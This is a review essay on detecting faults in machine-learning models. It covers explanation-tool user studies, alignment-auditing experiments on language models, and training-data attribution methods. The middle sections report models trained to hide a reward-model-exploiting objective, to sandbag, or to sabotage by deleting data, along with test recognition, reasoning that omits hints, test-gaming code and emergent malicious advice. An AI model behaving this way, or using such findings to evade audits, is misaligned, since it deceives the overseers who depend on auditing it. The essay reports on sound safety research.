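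The user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives participants a list of concepts and tells them to look for shortcuts. Participants first receive the classic example of a classifier that associates wolves with snow. They then mark the concepts that seem irrelevant among those used by two supposedly interpretable image models. The first model's concepts are image patches, and the second's are words. This is close to the condition in which Adebayo's participants did best, where they had concepts and a warning. However, the researchers added some potentially spurious words to the second model's list, so the task doesn't test whether an unanticipated shortcut would appear there.

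### Data scientists and their own tools

All of these experiments used images or sound, and many of the participants were amateurs. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with a table of census data, a trained model and a popular explanation tool. Six participants had a generalised additive model, which is inherently interpretable because it is a sum of one-feature curves. The other five had SHAP explanations of a boosted-tree model. Both models were about 90% accurate.

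Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six other data scientists about problems they met in their work, then planted several of these in the data. For example, people often fill in missing values with the average. To imitate this, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average age in the data. As a result, the model's predicted chance of a high income spiked at age 38.

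Even with a printed tutorial and a direct question from the researchers about the relationship between age and income, only four of the 11 participants identified the problem. Three noticed that two columns contained the same information about education, and three noticed that the bands for working hours were arbitrary. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. Ten of the 11 did recognise that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but the question more or less suggested the answer.

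These rates are very uncertain because there were so few participants; four out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in ten to two in three. Kaur and colleagues therefore surveyed 197 data scientists. They report that few respondents could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and that respondents trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available and produced charts. Respondents leaned towards deploying the models even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do so.

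A simple model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Participants saw either two or eight features, but everyone saw the same predictions.

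People who saw a formula with two features were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The formula also made it harder to catch large mistakes. For example, the model's estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high, and people who could see the formula corrected for this less than those who could not. Kaur and colleagues summarise the explanation as information overload. Someone checking how much each bathroom adds to the price may not notice that three bathrooms are odd for a one-bedroom apartment.

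This is strong evidence against assuming that clear models make people better judges of individual predictions. It is less relevant to finding defects, because the participants had to price apartments, not review the model. A property expert with an afternoon to examine the formula might well object that it overvalued bathrooms.

Poor explanations can also do harm. In a study reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people learned from examples to predict an image classifier's decisions. One group received uninformative explanations, to test whether an extra picture would help just by making people more engaged. This group predicted the decisions less well than people who had no explanations.

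### From planted defects to real ones

Planted defects are easier to find than many real ones. Experimenters usually plant a shortcut that determines most predictions and is often easy to see. A real shortcut may affect only some predictions, and it may be hard to see, like a blurred background rather than a hospital tag. If a method misses a strong planted shortcut, it probably won't find a weaker one of the same sort, so failures in these experiments are more informative than successes.

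In other respects the experimental task was harder than real work. Adebayo's participants saw a small number of dogs, could not run the model on their own pictures, and had to decide whether to recommend it. A hospital's developers have more time and can ask a radiologist what a bright patch on a map might be. They also don't have to judge the model from the map alone. If the map makes them suspicious, they can run a stress test with pasted tags, as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm their planted faults. That test is quick and avoids the false alarms that heat maps produce for sound models.

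Explanations are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. The one-point drop in ratings from people who knew nothing about shortcuts might be enough to prompt a test, if a slightly uneasy developer would investigate further. But Kaur's study, which had the most realistic participants, gives little reason to expect that. Most of its data scientists missed the fault, even with a working model, their usual kind of tool and a question about the column that contained it.

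## Experiments that plant behaviours in language models and test whether auditors find them

The people who judged the dog classifiers saw different explanations, but none of them could inspect the model's internals or search its training data. Experiments on language models can vary this access. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, then give one investigator only a chat window, another the model's activations as well, and a third the text the model learned from. If a fault stays hidden because the model is opaque, the investigator with the activations should do clearly better than the one with only the chat window.

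### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from its reward model, a second network that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, but the scores only approximate what people want, so the chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the scoring.

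*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, the training text included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and some were not, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

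Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a sparse autoencoder, prompts designed to reveal it, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The fourth team's failure suggests that opacity matters, though a single failure could also be bad luck. The team had neither the weights nor the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two it needed.

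Anthropic's later *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own next steps. One agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents succeeded on the hidden-objective model when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The successful autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

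The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, needs no such access. It consists of two copies of the model under audit. One learns to turn an activation into a short English passage, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from it. The researchers trained the pair on general text without the invented documents. When an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, the tool's passages sometimes described this as a known bias of reward models. Agents that could use this tool and chat with the model could identify the objective, whereas sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't help.

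*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports a success rate of only 12% to 15%, though that was four to five times the baseline. The tool's output also includes made-up details, and a version trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. So the model's internals can partly replace the training data here, though most attempts failed.

Access to the training data did not guarantee that agents would find the fault either. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the data. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there, while those with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

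### AuditBench

An experiment on one model with one hidden aim is weak evidence about auditing in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in four models. Two of the four learned from example conversations showing the behaviour, and two from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, one in each pair more strongly than the other.

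The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model being audited, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three tools that helped most never touched the model's internals. In each case a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts:

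- In text completion, the suspect model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.
- In user sampling, the suspect model writes the user's side of a conversation, which can reveal what sort of user it met in training. The agent succeeded in 53.2% of runs.
- In prefilling, the suspect model has to continue a reply that somebody else has begun. The agent succeeded in 51.6% of runs.

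When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than chat.

Tools that read or alter activations did worse. They were most useful on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they would produce if the network stopped there.

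The models that were hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Success on these averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. This should worry developers more than the overall average, because a model that develops a fault by accident probably learns it from examples, since nobody writes documents describing a fault they don't know about.

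### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Some of the tools failed even though they produced the right evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that just reproduces the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditing agent saw these features, but it asked the model some general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

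Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found other causes for it. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. Other tools misled the agent. One altered the activations to make the model more honest, but the altered model often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

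The sparse autoencoder clearly helped in some cases. One behaviour was a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed particular laws. On one model with this bias, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose features gave the agent reason to ask about AI policy. Two of the prompting tools did better, each leading the agent to the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

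The gap resembles what Kaur and colleagues saw among data scientists, most of whom didn't recognise a fault even when looking at a chart of it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available. But a better agent would presumably improve results with the prompting tools too.

### Sound models among the suspects

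AuditBench is lenient in that the agent can rely on every model having something to find and isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether it has a fault, and a false alarm can delay a sound product or take up time needed to check a faulty one.

The task is much harder when some of the models have no planted behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that perform below their ability on tests. The auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

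Anthropic had better results with models that did not try to hide their behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two normal ones. An automated agent produced thousands of test conversations, and a researcher who had two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this 1 time in 32.

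The agent's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations individually, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, obscured these flags. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Recent models recognise tests more often than earlier ones did, which weakens evidence based on behaviour alone. Passages from Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, which describe a model's internals in words, suggested that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of conversations with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that such figures are useful for comparing situations but don't measure how strongly a model believes anything. The passages can still help show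 whether a model has recognised a test, which a transcript often can't.

### When the model's own account is true, missing or false

Investigators don't need to look inside a model that describes its own behaviour accurately. An experiment that ignores this can credit a tool with finding something they could have learned by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by setting in advance how each model would explain itself.

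Researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation that cited irrelevant facts, and a third learned no explanation. An agent then saw ten decisions, in most cases with the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions. The table shows the percentage the agent predicted correctly.

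| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a margin of about two points either way. A true explanation helped more than any internal tool, and a false one was slightly worse than no explanation. Only two of the internal tools, the gradient and a related method called relevance patching, consistently improved on the ten decisions alone.

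Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but almost none of the variation in the autoencoder's. An autoencoder feature or a probe might show that the model had registered the colour of the car, for example, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the best internal tool, the gradient, did about as well as a simple program that saw only the ten decisions but assumed that the rule was a decision tree. The program scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. For rules that used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61% on the models with no explanation, which is not much better than guessing. Ten examples are probably too few to identify a rule that complicated, and none of the internal tools compensated for the lack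 of examples.

### Hints that written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the easiest explanation to consult, and researchers have a simple way of testing whether it is faithful:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
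3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times, or in about 29% of the hinted runs. In those cases, the rate of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

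The newer figures are higher, but models may not have improved, because the figures depend on who decides what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of marking the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

These omissions matter more to someone who has to trust one particular answer than to a developer looking for a recurring fault. Nobody can rely on a single answer if the reasoning leaves out the decisive factor even a tenth of the time, but a developer may need only one mention to find the fault. If a hint appears in the model's reasoning for 25% of the answers it affects, and each case is independent, a developer who reads the reasoning for ten affected answers has a 94% chance of seeing the hint at least once.

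The cases aren't independent, because models mention some influences often and others hardly ever. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Chen and colleagues likewise found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. At a rate of 2%, the chance that ten affected answers include at least one mention is only 18%.

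A developer who reads or stores only the final answers also misses most of the evidence of the hint's influence. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only about 28.6%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

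Defenders of written reasoning reply that it can be very informative even when it is incomplete. A model can follow a professor's suggestion in one step, without writing anything down. But in a long calculation or a complicated plan, the model has to use the text to keep track of intermediate results, which a reader can then follow. The sabotage experiment offers some support, since one of the saboteurs wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, though nobody had trained that model to hide its aims.

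The reply is less reassuring about shortcuts. A model can diagnose illness from a metal tag without intermediate steps, so the tag need not appear in its reasoning.

### Behaviours nobody planted

The way researchers plant a behaviour affects which tools seem to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando* with a gentler method, because the original training had damaged their ability to hold an ordinary conversation. The logit lens tended to become more useful on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so some of its earlier poor performance may have come from the damage.

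Planting can also make a behaviour too easy to find. Wang and colleagues report that training a model on invented documents can leave traces of the planted topic in its activations, even when it processes unrelated text. That may be one reason models trained this way were the easiest to audit in AuditBench.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by studying behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI model flag anything unexpected. An agent then looked for the cause by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min", but "max" didn't set the maximum. When the agent renamed the inputs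 "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second agent to predict which edits would change a behaviour. They gave it the conversation, with or without one of three tools that read activations, including sparse and natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had been useful in earlier auditing games. The result was the same for two target models and when the second agent came from any of three companies.

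The likely reason is that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a conversation about recipes. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it is expected to appear there. The tools' outputs generally mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

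Internal tools might still be useful for suggesting what to test. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the natural language autoencoder's passages repeatedly referred to the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Karvonen and colleagues respond that in all four published cases of this kind, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

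The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. The models improved greatly, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well. The skill evidently came from the data and not from any special access to their own workings.

These results cover only behaviours whose cause can be exposed by editing the prompt, and the tools could only read activations, not change them. Editing the prompt was the most successful method for these behaviours and cost one or two dollars per investigation. This automated stress test doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular cause beforehand, but the behaviour has to look odd. The tag detector's answers at the first hospital were right 95% of the time, so the test would have had little to flag.

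## Tracing a fault back to the training data

Editing a prompt can show which part of the input triggers a behaviour, but not which training examples led the model to respond that way. To correct the training data, developers need to know which examples are at fault, such as the half-translated ones behind Claude Opus 4.6's reply in Russian.

A trained model contains no record linking its behaviour to particular examples. Training adjusts almost every parameter slightly to reduce the error on a small batch of examples, then repeats this with the next batch. Each parameter is therefore the sum of small changes from a great many examples. A developer who found the exact neuron that detects metal tags still couldn't tell from its weights which X-rays had produced it.

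The direct way to test whether a training example caused a fault is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Someone could do this for every example in a set of 1,000 X-rays with a small model, but nobody can do it for a large language model trained on billions of documents, so researchers estimate the result instead.

### Estimating the effect of one example

The usual estimate is an influence function. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trace it to robust statistics, which studies how much a few bad data points can distort an estimate. They credit Koh and Liang with adapting it to deep learning in 2017.

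Training searches for the parameters $\theta^*$ that give the lowest average loss over $n$ examples, where the loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures the model's error on example $z$. Each example has a gradient, $\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$, which gives the rate at which its loss changes with each parameter. At the lowest point of the average loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing one example upsets this balance, and the parameters have to move until the remaining gradients sum to zero. They move less where the average loss curves more sharply. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of the average loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. To a first approximation, removing example $z$ moves the parameters by $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$.

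Developers want to know about an output $f$, usually the loss on some test example, so they multiply this movement by the output's own gradient:

$$f_{\text{without } z} - f_{\text{with } z} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

The effect of a training example is the test gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient, divided by the number of training examples.

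Suppose someone estimates an average from the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the 10 is a typing error. This is a model with one parameter, $\theta$. If the loss for each value $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the average loss is lowest at the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss there is $4 - z$, and the Hessian is 1. The model's output is $\theta$ itself, so the output's gradient is also 1. For the faulty 10, the formula gives $\frac{1}{4} \times (4 - 10) = -1.5$, so the predicted estimate without it is 2.5. Retraining, by averaging 1, 2 and 3, gives 2.

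| Value removed | Its gradient | Predicted new estimate | Actual new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | −6 | 2.5 | 2 |

The formula ranks the four values correctly, with the 10 far ahead, but underestimates the effect of removing each one by a quarter, because it divides by four when only three values are left. It gives the rate at which the estimate starts to move as the weight of the 10 goes down, and assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to zero. That is nearly true for a small reduction: if the 10 counts for 0.9 of a value, the estimate is 3.846 and the formula predicts 3.85. But the rate rises as the weight falls, because each remaining value makes up a larger share of the total weight.

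For a simple model like this one, dividing the predicted change by $1 - \frac{1}{4}$, where $\frac{1}{4}$ is the removed value's share of the total curvature, gives the actual change, $-2$.

In a large dataset, the error in predicting the effect of removing one example is negligible even without the correction. With 1,000 copies of each value, deleting a single 10 changes the mean by about 0.0015, as the formula predicts. But the error returns when all 1,000 faulty values are deleted, because the predictions add up to 1.5 while the mean actually changes by 2. Many defects also come from groups of examples. No single X-ray caused the model to look for tags, so each has a tiny influence, and the developers want to know the combined effect of hundreds of them.

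A high influence also doesn't mean that an example is wrong. The 10 would have the same influence if it were correct and the other three values were typing errors.

### What goes wrong in deep networks

A network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A deeper problem, which Sindlinger and colleagues point out, is that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop before that, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Standard mathematical fixes make the Hessian's inverse usable, but the result then no longer estimates exactly what removing the example would do.

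*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found influence estimates fairly accurate in small, shallow image networks and often wrong in very deep and wide ones. The estimates were highly imprecise on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their quality also depended strongly on the training settings and on which test examples the researchers chose.

The alternative is to learn the effects by actually retraining the network. To build a datamodel, researchers train many copies of a network on random subsets of the data and record each copy's output on one test example. They then fit a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which training examples were in the subset, and each training example's weight is its score. The predictions are good, but *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) notes that an accurate datamodel may require training tens or even hundreds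 of thousands of networks.

TRAK, the method Park and colleagues developed, needs only a handful of trained models. It treats the network as approximately linear near its final parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and builds on a version of the corrected formula above. They report that it can match datamodels while being 100 to 1,000 times faster to compute.

They measured this with a test that has since become standard. Researchers retrain the network on random subsets of the data, predict each retrained network's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, and calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the outputs in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

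A later analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), attributes substantial error to the linear approximation, though highly influential examples still stand out from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy even that distinction. The proofs mainly cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many large networks.

### Following the whole training run

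MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives the best results, and it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the output would respond to a small change in each example's weight. When a random 1% of a small image classifier's training images were removed, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, an open language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

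Part of this advantage comes from a difference in the task. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so that each retrained network differed from the original only in its data. TRAK is designed to predict the average over many random starts. The fixed version is often better for finding a defect in an installed model.

Calculating the exact influence doesn't remove the error in the worked example, because the exact rate of change also gives a prediction of 2.5. MAGIC is very accurate when a small random part of the training data is removed, and less accurate when more is removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, 2026) retested MAGIC on an image classifier and found a correlation of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5%. Tagged X-rays make up half of the first hospital's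 data, so these tests are weak evidence that MAGIC could predict what the model would do without them.

Tracing one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That was about 15 minutes on one processor for a small image classifier, but would be prohibitive for the original training of a large language model. The language-model tests involved only fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, so they did not cover faults from the earlier training.

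Chen and colleagues tried to share the computation among many outputs. With 50 backward passes for 500 outputs instead of one pass each, their method beat the other low-compute methods, but its correlations were only 0.34 on images and 0.39 on a small language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for MAGIC. Investigating a single fault may take less compute than these figures suggest, because one pass can handle any weighted combination of outputs. A developer with 50 misdiagnosed patients could use one pass to look for the training examples that raised the average loss on all 50.

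### Tracing what a language model learned

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues approximated the Hessian to scale influence functions up to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They checked their estimates against a substitute for actual retraining that takes less compute and describes how the finished model would shift if an example's weight changed and the model had to stay close to its present state. The influential passages also varied considerably with model size, so the researchers were unsure how far their findings applied to the larger model behind Anthropic's assistant. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites more recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

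Sindlinger and colleagues ran the missing check on a small scale:

1. Choose something a model can learn, such as a grammatical rule or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.
2. Remove the training sentences that contain it.
3. Train one model on all the data and another on what is left.
4. Keep the test questions that only the first model gets right, since the removed sentences must have made the difference.
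5. See whether influence functions rank the removed sentences near the top for those questions.

The largest models learned from about 5 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten training sentences that influence methods ranked highest had the right construction. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts. The influence rankings compared a correct sentence with an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself", so they required knowing the right answer.

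Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both.

The Wikipedia model knew 20.5% of the facts that its data supported reasonably well, and the removal step, which took out the sentences linking the names, lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Most of what the model knew, or guessed correctly, didn't depend on those sentences. In such cases, there is no short list of responsible examples for an attribution method to return.

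### Matching the text exactly

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a model's training data for word-for-word matches with its answer, without estimating what caused the answer. The system works for OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish all of their training data, which comes to 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest version. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because the system uses a sorted index, which works rather like a dictionary.

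To check the results, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how relevant the documents were to 98 conversations, on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document shown scored 1.82 on average, and the top five scored 1.50. In an earlier round, GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. The ratings measure whether a document is on the same topic, not whether it affected the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes.

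Exact matching can still settle some questions. When OLMo solved a competition math problem, the search found one of its calculations word for word in the training data. But small changes in wording can prevent a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested exact matching on program code with renamed variables. The method did well on very short snippets, but in snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match, leaving fragments that occur in many documents.

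### Faults that reading the data would not reveal

A keyword search or a careful reader may find the training data that causes a behaviour if that data resembles the behaviour. Two discoveries from 2025 show that the data sometimes looks completely different.

Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a trait to another model through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. After discarding anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list, they trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student was then more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

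Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per animal. In one version, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the effect depended on how the student was fine-tuned. It appeared with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, and was weak if the add-on was too small or too large. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The share was 50.4% when training and testing used the same system prompt, 19.9% when testing used a different one, and 12.9% when testing used none.

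Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact. That is a good reason to doubt that it spreads traits easily between models, but it is only partly reassuring for developers. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune. When training and testing both used a system prompt naming ChatGPT, wolves appeared in as many as 97.9% of answers, and a trait that appears under only one system prompt is easy to miss in testing. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation there because OpenAI's fine-tuning procedure isn't public.

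The number sequences contain the signal, but no reader would recognise it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token became when the teacher model had the trait. In an average sequence, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference for a love of owls and 71% for a tendency to give malicious answers. To find those tokens, a developer needs access to the teacher and a suspicion of what the trait might be.

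Training on a narrow fault can change a model's behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions showed no such change.

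A careful reader of this training data would notice the bad advice about cars, but would have no reason to expect the model to bring up bank robbery. Searching the data for banks or robbery wouldn't find the car advice either. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder for a reader to catch, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Mild misbehaviour appeared with 25% bad examples in health advice and 75% in code. Using a sparse autoencoder, they had found a feature inside the model that responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave. This feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, though the model still scored 0% on the misbehaviour test.

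This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, but the researchers acknowledge that they had an advantage most developers lack, because they already knew about the misbehaviour and could use it to choose the feature. Barez and colleagues describe a related technique that examines the data before fine-tuning. Researchers find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice, and then flag training examples that would push the model in that direction. The technique works on individual examples as well as whole datasets, but someone has to name the trait first.

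The experiments used artificial data, most of it uniformly bad. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary text written by people, broad misbehaviour appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or already had a mild problem. The misbehaviour was also easy to fix, since about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it.

### Checking the data without explaining the model

Some faults are easier to find by examining the data directly. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They trained a model for each set and flagged the examples whose labels differed most from its predictions. This did not require knowing how the model made those predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest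 sets, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

| Test set | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
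| 20 Newsgroups (messages) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |

Across the ten sets, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the average error rate was at least 3.3%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the examples that the method didn't flag.

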